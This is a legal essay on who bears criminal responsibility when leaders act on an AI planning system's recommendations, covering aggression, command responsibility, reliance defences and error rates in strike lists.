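Senior advisers were at greater risk of conviction than staff officers. Both the High Command and Ministries tribunals held that people at the policy level could be guilty through inaction if they knew the war was aggressive, could have influenced the policy and did not try. To avoid guilt, they did not have to succeed in changing the policy or warn the enemy. One judge in the Ministries case dissented, arguing that the crime required a positive act. On the majority's view, a national security adviser could be convicted for keeping quiet after seeing that an AI system was recommending an unlawful invasion.

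The Rome Statute makes that less likely. In 1997 Germany proposed replacing "shape or influence" with "control or direct", according to Just Security's *The Leadership Clause in the Crime of Aggression*, and states kept the new words in the definition they adopted in 2010. Some negotiators had feared that in a democracy the older test would cover a very large number of people. In other work, Kevin Jon Heller has called the change a retreat from Nuremberg, because the tribunals had accepted that private industrialists could be guilty and the new test excludes them.

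Nerlich, a legal adviser at the court writing in a personal capacity, reads the new words more broadly. He argues that the power to shape political and military decisions should be enough, because requiring complete control would limit the crime to dictators. A minister with that power who was only indirectly involved in the war could then be an accomplice. This reading is persuasive for ministers and chiefs of staff, but less so for an adviser who influences the leader without having any authority, because Article 22 requires judges to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

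### Builders and suppliers of an AI strategist

The industrialists' cases are the nearest precedent for AI companies. IG Farben, a chemical company, was the largest industrial corporation in Europe and had helped Germany rearm. The judges acquitted its directors of crimes against peace, calling them "followers and not leaders". They worried that a broader rule would make criminals of farmers who grew food for the army. Heller finds that conclusion questionable, since one director had admitted that the company's foreign policy and the Nazis' were "largely inseparable". The judges who tried managers of the arms maker Krupp dismissed the charge before the defence presented its case. Neither tribunal ruled out convicting an industrialist in principle.

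*Non-State Accessories Will Not Be Immune from Prosecution for Aggression* (Calderon-Meza, 2017) argues from the Krupp charges that people outside government can face prosecution. The Rome Statute is a serious obstacle, because Article 25 applies the leadership test for aggression to every form of participation, including assistance. A chief executive does not direct a state's military action merely because the company's model proposed an invasion and the government agreed. That would change if the executive joined in the decisions and had real power over them. National courts may have more room, since the criminal codes of Germany, Poland and Ukraine do not spell out a leadership test, although according to Just Security the test is implicit in customary law.

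The knowledge requirement also protects suppliers. Judge Paul Hebert wrote in the Farben case that the defendants had joined in rearmament with "reckless disregard of the consequences", but he agreed to acquit because recklessness was not enough. He added that an acquittal would have been extremely doubtful if one person had known everything known within the company. Knowledge could easily be divided in the same way at an AI company. One team may know how the model weighs civilian deaths while another knows which government is using it and for what, and a court that tries only individuals cannot combine their knowledge.

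Suppliers are more exposed to charges of assisting war crimes, which have no leadership test. Article 25 mentions "providing the means" for a crime, but the supplier must have acted for the purpose of facilitating it. A company that sells planning software to make money, or even to help its customer win, does not have that purpose. The rule on contributing to a group's crime is easier to meet, since knowing the group's intention can be enough. It probably does not cover the developers of a general-purpose model, who may not know which war it will serve. It could cover a contractor who works beside the planning staff, learns that the commanders mean to strike civilian targets, and keeps tuning the system for them.

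Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, warn that armed forces are coming to depend on proprietary "black box" models. A supplier may therefore know of a flaw that commanders cannot see. A supplier that hides the flaw is more likely to breach its contract than the Rome Statute, because knowing that a model is unreliable does not mean knowing that its users intend a crime.

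### The order to cut the power

In the example campaign, the government was already at war when the minister approved Plan A. If that government had started an aggressive war, the approval might count as part of executing that war. If it was defending itself, the crime of aggression would not apply, and a prosecutor would look at the strikes on the city's grid.

In a similar real case, the International Criminal Court issued warrants in June 2024 for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and General Valery Gerasimov over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system between October 2022 and March 2023. JURIST's *ICC issues arrest warrants for top Russia defense officials* (2024) lists the two war crimes described above among the charges, along with a crime against humanity. Some of the installations may have been military objectives, but the judges considered that even there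 the expected civilian harm "would have been clearly excessive", according to The New Nation's *ICC issues arrest warrants for Russian army chief, former defence minister*. Shoigu set the main objectives and tasks for the troops, according to PISM's *ICC Issues Arrest Warrant for Gens. Shoigu and Gerasimov*, so working at the level of strategy did not protect him from a warrant. But a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime, and neither man has stood trial.

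For Plan A, much depends on the purpose of the blackout. A power station that supplies an army can be a military objective. But if the aim was to make civilian life so hard that the enemy government gave in, that hardship is not a military advantage. The law weighs civilian harm against a "concrete and direct" military advantage, so someone has to be able to say what the advantage was. This is difficult for the defence because the staff cannot check why the system included the blackout. The system's 70% is the chance that the whole plan brings a ceasefire, so it doesn't show what the blackout adds. The law also compares the harm from an attack with the advantage from that same attack, so it doesn't help the defence that Plan B would have killed more people.

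The prosecution also faces difficulties, because it must prove either that the minister meant to attack something known to be civilian or that the minister knew the harm would be clearly excessive. The legal adviser's warning proves the minister knew that hospitals depended on the grid, but not that patients would die in large numbers, because the minister may have assumed that generators would keep the hospitals running. Failing to ask about the generators may have been reckless, but recklessness is generally not enough under Article 30. The separate crime of directing attacks against hospitals does not apply either, because the hospitals were not the target.

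The case is stronger against anyone who ordered another strike on the grid after learning of the deaths. Headquarters learned of them in week three and the minister in week four. If the minister gave no new order but let the strikes continue into week five, a charge of ordering them would have to rest on the original approval. The prosecution would do better to ask whether the minister had a duty to stop them.

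## Whether superiors are liable for what their forces did under the plan

A superior can be guilty of crimes that he or she neither ordered nor wanted. To prove command responsibility, a prosecutor must show that people under the superior's control committed crimes, that the superior knew or had enough reason to know of them, and that he or she did too little to prevent or punish them. Command responsibility is the natural charge against the minister in the example campaign if he or she merely let the strikes on the grid continue.

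### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The modern doctrine dates from 1945, when an American military commission in Manila tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the commander of Japanese forces in the Philippines. The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the main passages in *United States, In re Yamashita*. Prosecutors listed 123 acts by his soldiers, including a plan to exterminate much of the population of one province, where more than 25,000 unarmed people were victims. They charged that Yamashita had "failed to discharge his duty as commander to control" his troops, and did not allege that he had ordered any of the acts. The commission sentenced him to death. In February 1946 the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand, holding that a commander must take "such appropriate measures as are within his power" to prevent such crimes.

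Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that American forces had spent months cutting Yamashita's communications and breaking up his army, and were now condemning him for losing control of it. The majority answered that the commission had taken his difficulties into account. Later law partly meets Murphy's objection, because it requires that the superior had real control over the troops and specifies how much he must have known to be liable.

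Additional Protocol I put the doctrine into a treaty in 1977. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by their forces and by other persons under their control. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or should have concluded as much from information they had, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) points out that the protocol sets duties under the law of war, for which states answer, while the statutes of the international courts make individuals criminally liable. The UN Security Council wrote such a rule into the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals in the 1990s, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute followed in 1998. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Zamani, 2025) also traces the doctrine from Yamashita to Article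 28.

### Effective control

The Yugoslavia tribunal set out the test of control in the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia. A superior has effective control if he or she has the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Formal rank only creates a presumption of control, which the defence can rebut, and a person with no rank can still have effective control. The ICC's trial judges later listed signs of control in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own militia. They looked at whether a superior's orders were followed, and whether he could discipline or replace people, send units into battle or withdraw them, and control weapons and money. A broken chain of command, or troops who ignored orders, would suggest that he lacked control.

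Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) note in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that even strong influence is not control. A planner is therefore not a superior of a general's troops, even if the general adopts every suggestion the planner makes. A minister normally is their superior, provided the generals would in fact obey an order to stop. For civilian superiors, Article 28 also requires that the crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. A prosecutor is unlikely to have difficulty proving this when the minister personally approved the campaign.

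### A crime by someone under that control

A superior is liable for what subordinates did only if one of them committed a crime. The prosecution does not have to name the individual culprits, but in Spadaro's view it must show that somebody satisfied every element of a crime, including the mental element.

This could defeat a prosecution over Plan A. The crew that bombs a substation probably knows nothing about the hospitals on the same line. If so, the crew has not launched an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, and its superiors cannot be liable for a crime it did not commit. A guilty subordinate is easier to find at headquarters, where an officer who reads that patients are dying and then adds the next substation to the target list knows much more than the crew.

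### What the superior knew or should have found out

The courts have used three standards for superiors who deny that they knew.

| Standard | Who it applies to | What the prosecution must prove | A superior who never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Had reason to know" | All superiors before the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | Information available to the superior gave notice of crimes | Not guilty merely for failing to ask |
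| "Should have known" | Military commanders under the Rome Statute | A reasonable commander in those circumstances would have known | Can be guilty |
| "Consciously disregarded" | Civilian superiors under the Rome Statute | The superior ignored information that clearly indicated crimes | Not guilty without such information |

Part of the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, turned on the difference between "had reason to know" and "should have known". His trial judges had read the first to mean the second. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), the appeals judges reversed them in 2004, rejected negligence as a basis for liability, and required that the superior had information actually available to him that put him on notice. The appeals judges in the Čelebići case had already held that general information was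 enough, without details of a particular crime.

The Rome Statute sets a stricter standard for military commanders. In the Bemba case, a pre-trial chamber read "should have known" as a duty to actively find out what one's troops are doing, even if no report has arrived. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that a commander cannot plead ignorance of technology and must scrutinise what a machine reports. A commander who does so and reaches a reasonable but wrong conclusion is not liable. Zamani doubts that the standard can work when commanders don't understand the systems they use. National doctrine gives them little guidance. In Australia, for example, The Cove finds that neither main targeting manual settles which standard applies when a recommendation comes from AI. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Denmark tell its commanders how each system was trained and tested and what its risks are.

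These worries matter less for a campaign plan than for an autonomous weapon, because a general can understand a report that patients are dying after a strike on the power grid without knowing why the software chose that target.

Most ministers come under the civilian standard, which is the hardest of the three to prove. ICC judges relied on it in November 2024 when they issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, describing both as civilian superiors in connection with attacks on civilians. But Article 28 applies the stricter military standard to anyone "effectively acting as a military commander", whether or not they are a soldier. A minister who picks targets daily might qualify. So might a US defence secretary, whom the law places in the operational chain of command between the President and the generals.

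### Necessary and reasonable measures

Bemba sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002, where its members murdered, raped and pillaged. In 2016 he became the first person the ICC convicted as a commander, and it sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two, mainly because the majority thought the trial judges had wrongly assessed the measures he took to prevent or punish the crimes.

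Bemba had set up inquiries, which the trial judges found too limited in "mandate, execution, and/or results". As Buchan and Tsagourias summarise the appeal, such shortcomings count against a commander only if they were serious, he was aware of them, and he had both the authority and the practical ability to correct them. Judges must also consider the scale of the crimes, how reliable the evidence was at the time, and the difficulties of commanding troops from far away. A commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and judges should not assess him with hindsight.

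The ruling is lenient toward superiors who are far from the front, and the two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. That leniency may be less helpful to a leader with modern command software, because a minister who sees much the same display as the operator at the front will find it hard to use distance as a defence.

The measures that the Bemba trial judges mentioned were training, securing reports that operations had been lawful, issuing specific orders, postponing operations and removing violent subordinates. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence site, says commanders should treat a challenge to a machine's output as good leadership rather than insubordination. A headquarters where junior officers feel free to question the plan is more likely to pass bad news up quickly.

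### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Some lawyers would extend command responsibility to machines, so that a commander would answer for a weapon's acts as he would for a soldier's. Human Rights Watch thought in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons resembled soldiers closely enough for the doctrine to apply, but expected commanders to escape liability in most cases.

Buchan and Tsagourias make the fullest case for extending command responsibility to autonomous weapons. They argue that soldiers are subordinates because they work within a system of command and control, and that an autonomous cyber weapon does too. Its commander can give it orders, limit where and when it operates, watch it, correct it and withdraw it. Spadaro replies that commanders do the same with every weapon, yet nobody considers other weapons subordinates. She also argues that commanders cannot have effective control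 over something they can never punish or refer for prosecution.

A superior who can stop a weapon but not punish it may still have effective control, because the ICC's trial judges defined that as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them *or* refer them to the authorities. Buchan and Tsagourias add that the judges understood "repress" to include restraining, which would cover taking a faulty weapon out of service.

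Spadaro has a stronger argument when she asks what crime the machine has committed. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a weapon programmed to destroy a target could be said to know that the target will be destroyed, but they prefer to argue that a wrongful act is enough even if nobody had a guilty mind. They point out that if a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians, the soldier may be excused but the commander who failed to prevent it is not. Spadaro answers that such a soldier is an exception among people who can normally be guilty, whereas no machine ever can be.

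The underlying disagreement is about what the superior is guilty of. In the Halilović case, the Yugoslavia tribunal treated command responsibility as punishment for the superior's own neglect. Buchan and Tsagourias agree, and on that view the subordinate's state of mind matters less. But Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes superiors responsible for the crimes themselves, and Article 22 requires judges to construe crimes strictly, so Spadaro's reading should prevail at the ICC.

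According to Spadaro, Peter Margulies proposes reconfiguring command responsibility to cover some forms of machine criminality. She objects that anyone nominally in control would then always be liable for negligence, contrary to the principle that there is no punishment without fault. A defender of Margulies could reply that military commanders can already be convicted under Article 28 for negligently failing to discover a crime. But that crime is currently one that a human being committed with a guilty mind, and when a machine malfunctions there may be no such person.

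James Kraska avoids the question of whether a weapon is a subordinate by using a broader idea of command accountability, which Spadaro describes as including administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal liability. The drawback is that a commander may receive only a reprimand for something that would have put them on trial if a human subordinate had done it.

The newest proposal, Scharf and Bazzy's *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026), deals with decision-support systems rather than weapons. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat systems such as Israel's Lavender as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to see that the system is properly designed and tested, and the duty to discipline subordinates would apply to the people responsible for the system. They would also count developers and procurement officers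 as commanders. That goes too far, since a developer who influences a strike does not thereby control the forces that carry it out. Even Buchan and Tsagourias, who accept machine subordinates, exclude manufacturers and developers. If the one disciplined is always a human, it would also be simpler to call that person the subordinate, as the law already does.

### A machine that plans and people who fight

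None of these arguments fits Plan A very well, because they all treat the machine as the commander's subordinate. A system that proposes a campaign works alongside the commander or, if the minister adopts its plan and passes it down, is in effect the commander's superior. Buchan and Tsagourias want commanders to question a weapon's reports partly so that the commander does not become the weapon's subordinate, but delegating strategy to a machine puts the commander in that position from the start.

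The system is not a superior either. It can't be prosecuted, and its influence on the minister is not effective control over the army. A human strategist in that position would not be liable as a superior either, though he or she could be liable in some other way, such as for inducing a crime. Replacing the strategist with software therefore removes hardly anyone from the reach of command responsibility.

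As long as people carry out the plan, command responsibility applies much as it did before. If soldiers shoot prisoners during an advance that the software proposed, their superiors are as liable as they would be if the general staff had written the plan. But the doctrine does not cover the plan's failure, because a wrong forecast is not a subordinate's crime. Of the 6,000 civilians who died in the example, it covers only those who were killed criminally.

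Much more accountability is lost if machines also do the fighting, because there may be no soldier with the guilty mind that the crime requires. Malik and colleagues add that a system working at machine speed may produce no information that could alert a commander before the harm is done. Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics exaggerate this accountability gap, because soldiers' honest mistakes go unpunished too. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that the gap arises because it is difficult to attribute war crimes to people with little or no control over the weapon. Heller has a point about mistakes, but replacing a human unit with drones also removes people who can refuse an unlawful order, report a crime and testify about it afterwards.

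Spadaro offers a partial remedy. The first unlawful strike by a malfunctioning weapon may not be a crime by anyone, but it puts everyone on notice. An operator who keeps using the weapon, knowing what it will do, can commit a crime, and a superior who fails to withdraw it from use can be liable for that crime. This works well if strikes are days apart, but at a thousand strikes a day, many could follow the first before anyone has read a report on it. Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) instead defines the human control that a weapon must allow by what a responsible commander needs.

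### American military law and discipline

The United States has joined neither the protocol nor the court, and its military code has no general equivalent of Article 28. Prosecutors can charge a commander who took part in a crime or encouraged it, but the usual charge for neglect alone is dereliction of duty, which carries a far lighter sentence than a war crime.

American courts martial have also been more lenient about knowledge than the commission that tried Yamashita. Captain Ernest Medina commanded the company that massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. At his trial in 1971, the judge told the panel that it could hold Medina responsible for his men's killings only if he had actually known of them, and the panel acquitted him. But the statute under which American military commissions try foreign detainees includes a "should have known" standard.

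Administrative discipline requires much less proof. Senior officers can relieve a commander, issue a reprimand or end a career without proving that anyone committed a crime. After an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers administrative accountability an overlooked route.

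Military discipline is attractive when a machine made the plan, because it can deal with careless supervision or a badly run campaign as well as with crimes. Its weakness is that the armed forces judge their own people, often in private. It also does not normally extend to a civilian minister, whom the military code does not generally cover and whom only the head of government or the legislature can remove.

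### The commander and the minister, week by week

Suppose that the ICC had jurisdiction over the example campaign. The commander is the general whose headquarters ran it.

In weeks one and two both superiors had control, but it is doubtful that there was a crime. Nothing in the facts shows that anyone at headquarters yet knew patients would die in clearly excessive numbers, and unless someone did, neither superior is liable, however careless they were. If a planning officer had known that the hospitals had fuel for only two days and had sent the bombers anyway, the commander could be liable for not finding out, particularly if he or she had heard the legal adviser's warning. The minister would probably not be liable, since a warning that hospitals depend on the grid does not clearly indicate that a crime is under way.

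The commander's position changes in week three, when the reports of deaths arrive. Anyone at headquarters who understood them and scheduled another strike may have committed the crime of launching a clearly excessive attack. If the commander ordered that strike with the same knowledge, it is simpler to charge the commander directly with that crime. If subordinates ordered it, the commander is liable for failing to stop them. That the staff withheld the reports is a weak defence, because a reasonable general would have asked how the blackout was affecting the hospitals. The Bemba appeal leaves some room to check whether the reports were true, and it would look reasonable to pause the strikes for two days to do so, but not to continue them as planned during the check.

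The minister knew nothing in week three. Under the civilian standard, that is a good defence unless the minister had asked not to be told. It is a poor defence under the military standard, which applies if the minister effectively acts as a commander, because a commander who has heard a lawyer's warning about hospitals should have been asking for reports from the first day. The minister's liability for week three may therefore depend on how closely he or she had been running the war.

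The minister learned of the deaths in week four, so liability from then on depends on what he or she did next. A report of dying patients, together with the earlier warning, is about as clear an indication as a civilian is likely to get. A minister who ordered a halt that day probably did enough, even if the generals took until week five to carry it out. Asking the system for a new forecast and waiting for the answer was probably not enough. If the minister's order finally stopped the strikes, that is also good evidence that he or she had the power to stop them a week earlier.

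Even then the charge would cover only some of the 900 hospital deaths. Article 28 concerns crimes that result from a superior's failure to exercise proper control. The judges in Bemba disagreed about how close the link between the failure and the crimes must be, and some denied that the prosecution has to prove one at all. If a link is required, the minister cannot be liable for attacks before he or she knew of the danger. Patients may also have died in week five because of power stations wrecked in week one, so the prosecution would need to know which strikes caused which deaths.

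After the strikes, Article 28 also required both superiors to see that suspected crimes were punished or to refer them to the authorities, and failing to do so can be enough for liability on its own. The prosecution would have little trouble with causation on this charge, since a failure that comes after a crime cannot reasonably be required to have caused it. If officers at headquarters did commit a crime in week three, this may be the strongest charge against the minister, who by then had the reports and had almost eight more months of war in which to order an investigation.

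## Whether relying on the machine excuses a leader or makes matters worse

A leader charged over a plan like Plan A will probably argue that the system recommended it and that nobody had reason to doubt the system. International criminal law has no separate defence of relying on a machine, so the leader has to use the reliance to support an existing defence. Evidence of reliance can also help the prosecution.

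### Honest mistakes

The most promising defence is mistake of fact. Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses a person whose factual mistake "negates the mental element required by the crime". Under Article 30, that element usually includes knowing the relevant circumstances. Suppose a system labels a clinic as a barracks, and a commander believes the label and bombs the building. The commander did not know the building was civilian, and so did not intentionally attack a civilian object. Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to accept that an absurd mistake was honest.

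A mistake about the law is usually no excuse. If the software identified the clinic correctly but marked it as a lawful target, a commander who trusted the mark made a mistake of law. Mistakes of law are harder to tell from mistakes of fact when software scores strikes for proportionality. The court's *Elements of Crimes*, which sets out what the prosecution must prove for each offence, appears to require that the person who launched an excessive attack personally judged the harm to be excessive. A leader who saw "proportionate" on a screen and thought no further may never have made that judgement, though judges could still infer it from the figures the leader had seen.

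Those figures make it risky for a leader to plead reliance on the system. A minister who trusted the forecast for Plan A expected about 1,500 civilians to die, and cannot claim to have relied on the 70% figure but not the death estimate. Prosecutors usually struggle to prove what a leader foresaw, but here the briefing papers would prove it.

### Judging commanders on what they knew

In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg decided the Hostages case, against German generals who had served in south-eastern Europe. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, was also charged over the destruction of homes, bridges and ports in northern Norway, which his retreating army had carried out in late 1944 to hinder a Soviet pursuit. The Soviet forces did not pursue him as he had feared. The judges convicted Rendulic of other crimes but acquitted him of this one, because they considered the situation as it had appeared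 to him at the time and held that an honest error of judgement was not criminal. Piątkowski (2013), in *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare*, treats the case as a source of the "reasonable commander" standard, which covers decisions based on intelligence that later turns out to be outdated or false.

The standard protects commanders less than its history suggests. In the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), Nobuo Hayashi summarises a book on the case and concludes that an error must now be both honest and objectively reasonable to excuse a commander. A commander who fails to check the accuracy of available information does not meet that test. Hayashi wants the International Criminal Court to apply the same test under Article 32, which would deny that defence to people who chose not to know. That would be a good reform,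 but the test is hard to find in the article's present text.

Historians who contributed to the book doubt that Rendulic held the belief for which the judges excused him. He had thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. Josef Terboven, who ran the German occupation of Norway, had pressed for the wider devastation, and Hitler ordered it on 28 October 1944. Rendulic passed on the order the next day and cited military necessity. If the historians are right, the tribunal credited him with a judgement that other people had made for political reasons.

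A minister who adopts a machine's plan could benefit from the same mistake. The staff cannot say why Plan A includes the blackout, so the minister cannot honestly claim to have found the blackout necessary. The minister can claim at most to have believed that the system was good at making plans, and that belief needs separate evidence.

Rendulic also had very little information, since cold weather and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. A minister with a decision-support system may have the hospitals' fuel levels in a database but not see them in the briefing. Hayashi leaves open when information counts as "available" in such a case. A workable answer is that it was available if the minister could have got it in time by asking the staff an ordinary question.

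### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) explains that taking "feasible" precautions requires an armed force to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it, though it need not own the most sophisticated sensors. If doubt remains, it must get more information before attacking, and a bombing raid on mere suspicion is unlawful. Planners must also learn about the target's surroundings and check again if time has passed since they approved the attack. They therefore can't rely on a target list that a system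 compiled two weeks earlier without rechecking it.

Planners may rely on other people's work. Quéguiner accepts that those who decide on an attack seldom have personal knowledge of the target. The intelligence service answers for unreliable information, and the decision-makers answer if they misuse reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Software cannot be held responsible, so when it replaces an intelligence analyst, the people who selected it, tested it and supplied its data have to answer for its output.

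Breaking Article 57 makes the state responsible but is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute. At a trial, however, if the checks were easy and the leader refused to make them, the court has a reason to doubt that the mistake was honest.

### A recommendation is not an order

Article 33 sometimes excuses a person who committed a war crime on the orders of a government or a superior. Software is neither, so a minister who accepts its recommendation cannot use this defence.

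The minister may, however, order a general to carry out whatever the system recommends. The general can then plead Article 33, but only if the general was legally obliged to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An instruction to work through the system's target list looks lawful at first. If the list includes an obvious refugee camp, the order to strike it is probably manifestly unlawful, whether a person or the system chose the target. The defence also weakens as the general learns what the system tends to recommend.

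Giving such an order does not excuse the minister, who has still ordered the strikes in the sense of Article 25 and has also removed the discretion of the officer best placed to catch a mistake.

### When reliance is reasonable

Company directors and doctors depend on experts whose work they cannot fully check. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. But in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the state's supreme court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had seen no document supporting the price.

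In the English case *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, reasonable reliance excused a mistake. A junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery and asked a senior colleague to check it. The senior doctor missed the mistake. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that the junior doctor had not been negligent, because he had asked for the check. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a program cannot be at fault in a leader's place as the senior doctor could be in the junior's. These cases are also civil claims for compensation, so reliance that meets their standard should protect a leader in a criminal court, but reliance that falls short of it is not necessarily a crime.

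These rules imply four conditions for a leader, one of which is that somebody has tested the system for the use in question. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* notes that states must adequately test new weapons for compliance with the laws of war. Planning software should be tested to the same standard, even where it does not count as a weapon. The test has to resemble the task, since good results at recognising tanks are no evidence that a system can predict what a cabinet will do after a blackout. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, warns in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, which war constantly produces.

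The intelligence a commander relies on must also be sound. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that commanders or their advisers have to know where intelligence comes from, whether or not AI curated it. Investigators would ask whether it had been reasonable to rely on that intelligence and on any AI output.

The advice must be within the system's competence, as Delaware law requires of advice from experts. A system may be able to estimate which substations supply an air base but unable to judge whether the deaths caused by striking them would be excessive.

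Finally, the leader must not have ignored a warning. Good test results do not justify ignoring one, because they describe how a system performs in general, and a warning from a lawyer or an engineer usually concerns the decision at hand.

### What makes reliance worse

Knowledge of a system's failings is the clearest aggravating factor. A leader who has read that the system confuses schools with barracks cannot later claim that such a mistake was unexpected.

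Dismantling a safeguard can prove the same awareness, because a safeguard normally addresses a risk that someone has identified. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, reports that in 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to work on it. It scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions under Pete Hegseth. By then, studies of more than 2,000 incidents had attributed half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. A leader who removes such checks while speeding up targeting has trouble arguing that no one saw the danger, though a prosecutor would still have to connect the decision to a particular unlawful attack.

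Time pressure can excuse a hurried judgement if the enemy creates the pressure. Quéguiner accepts quicker procedures for targets that appear suddenly, as long as they leave room for real precautions. In Iraq in 2003, estimates of civilian harm reportedly worked fairly well for planned targets and poorly for sudden ones. A leader who sets a quota of a thousand strikes a day has created the pressure and should be excused much less. Time pressure is also a much weaker excuse for a hurried campaign plan, because the plan can nearly always wait a day for an answer about generators.

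The worst case is a leader who arranges not to know. A minister might tell staff to leave casualty ranges out of the briefing, or have the interface show only the recommended plan. In the Hostages case, the judges convicted Wilhelm List, who had commanded German forces in the Balkans, and held that not knowing the contents of reports sent to him was no defence. They said he should have demanded better reports if those he received were inadequate. Article 30 still requires the prosecution to prove knowledge, but an instruction to hide the bad figures is good evidence that the minister already had a fair idea of them.

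### Fifty wrong strikes that nobody can identify

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes and has a known error rate of 5%, where an error is a civilian target. If a leader approves the whole list, about 50 of the strikes will be on civilian targets, and nobody knows which ones.

The argument that the leader has knowledge starts from Article 30. The leader is aware that some of the strikes will hit civilians in the ordinary course of events, and not knowing which ones seems irrelevant. A person who slips 50 poisoned bottles into a shipment of 1,000 knows that people will die, and no court would excuse the poisoner for being unable to name them.

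On the other side, the crime is intentionally directing an attack at civilians, and the prosecution must prove this for a particular attack. The leader believed each target on the list was 95% likely to be military. A government that builds a long tunnel may also be nearly certain that a worker will die, but nobody calls that murder. The government differs from the poisoner, who also foresees deaths, because the tunnel has a legitimate purpose and the builders try to prevent deaths. By the same reasoning, a leader who aims only at military targets and tries to remove the errors has not directed attacks at civilians. Bo also reads the court's decision confirming the charges against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as requiring direct intent for such crimes, meaning that the person set out to attack civilians.

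A charge of launching a clearly excessive attack fits better, because it requires weighing the harm against the military advantage. Quéguiner counts people killed through mistaken identification among the collateral casualties of war. The outcome may depend on whether the court decides that the leader approved one operation or a thousand. If each wrong strike kills ten people, the leader should expect 500 deaths from the list as a whole. But if the court treats each of the thousand strikes as a separate attack, the expected toll from misidentification is half a person per strike, which will rarely look excessive.

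Recklessness is the most natural description of the leader's conduct, because the leader knew of a substantial risk and, if it could easily have been reduced, went ahead without good reason. But recklessness is generally not enough under Article 30, and Zamani reads the article as also excluding *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law term for foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it. For the same reason, the UN mission's finding of recklessness over the school in Minab would not be enough to convict anyone at the court.

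According to the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), Bo proposes that the intent required for these war crimes should include some kinds of risk-taking, so that courts could convict a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-assisted attack. She concedes that most cases of people working with machines would not meet even this lower standard, because the machine changes what its users perceive. That concession applies mainly to operators. Her proposal best fits a leader who has the machine's error rate in writing.

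Other courts may already have the power to punish recklessness. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, that the word includes recklessness. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that the protocol is narrower in another respect, because its crimes require death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute punishes launching the attack.

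Crootof argues that no one should be criminally liable if no one acts wilfully, although she calls the result a loophole for accidents and wants mechanisms to compensate the victims. Her principle does not settle the example, because the dispute is over whether approving a list with 50 expected errors counts as wilful.

With a better system the argument about knowledge starts to look strange. The following figures assume that errors occur independently.

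| Error rate | Wrong strikes expected in 1,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |

At a 0.5% error rate, the leader can still be practically certain that some strike will hit civilians. If near-certainty about the total were enough for guilt, this leader would be guilty too, as would almost anyone who ever ran a large air campaign with human analysts, which is a strong reason to reject that standard. Recklessness allows for degrees, and a risk ten times smaller is easier to justify, particularly if people would have made more mistakes. Bo cautions that this comparison is usually guesswork, since states have no agreed tolerable error rate and public statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She also cites Arthur Holland Michel, who considers even 99.9% accuracy inadequate if the military cannot explain how it applies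 the law in the remaining cases.

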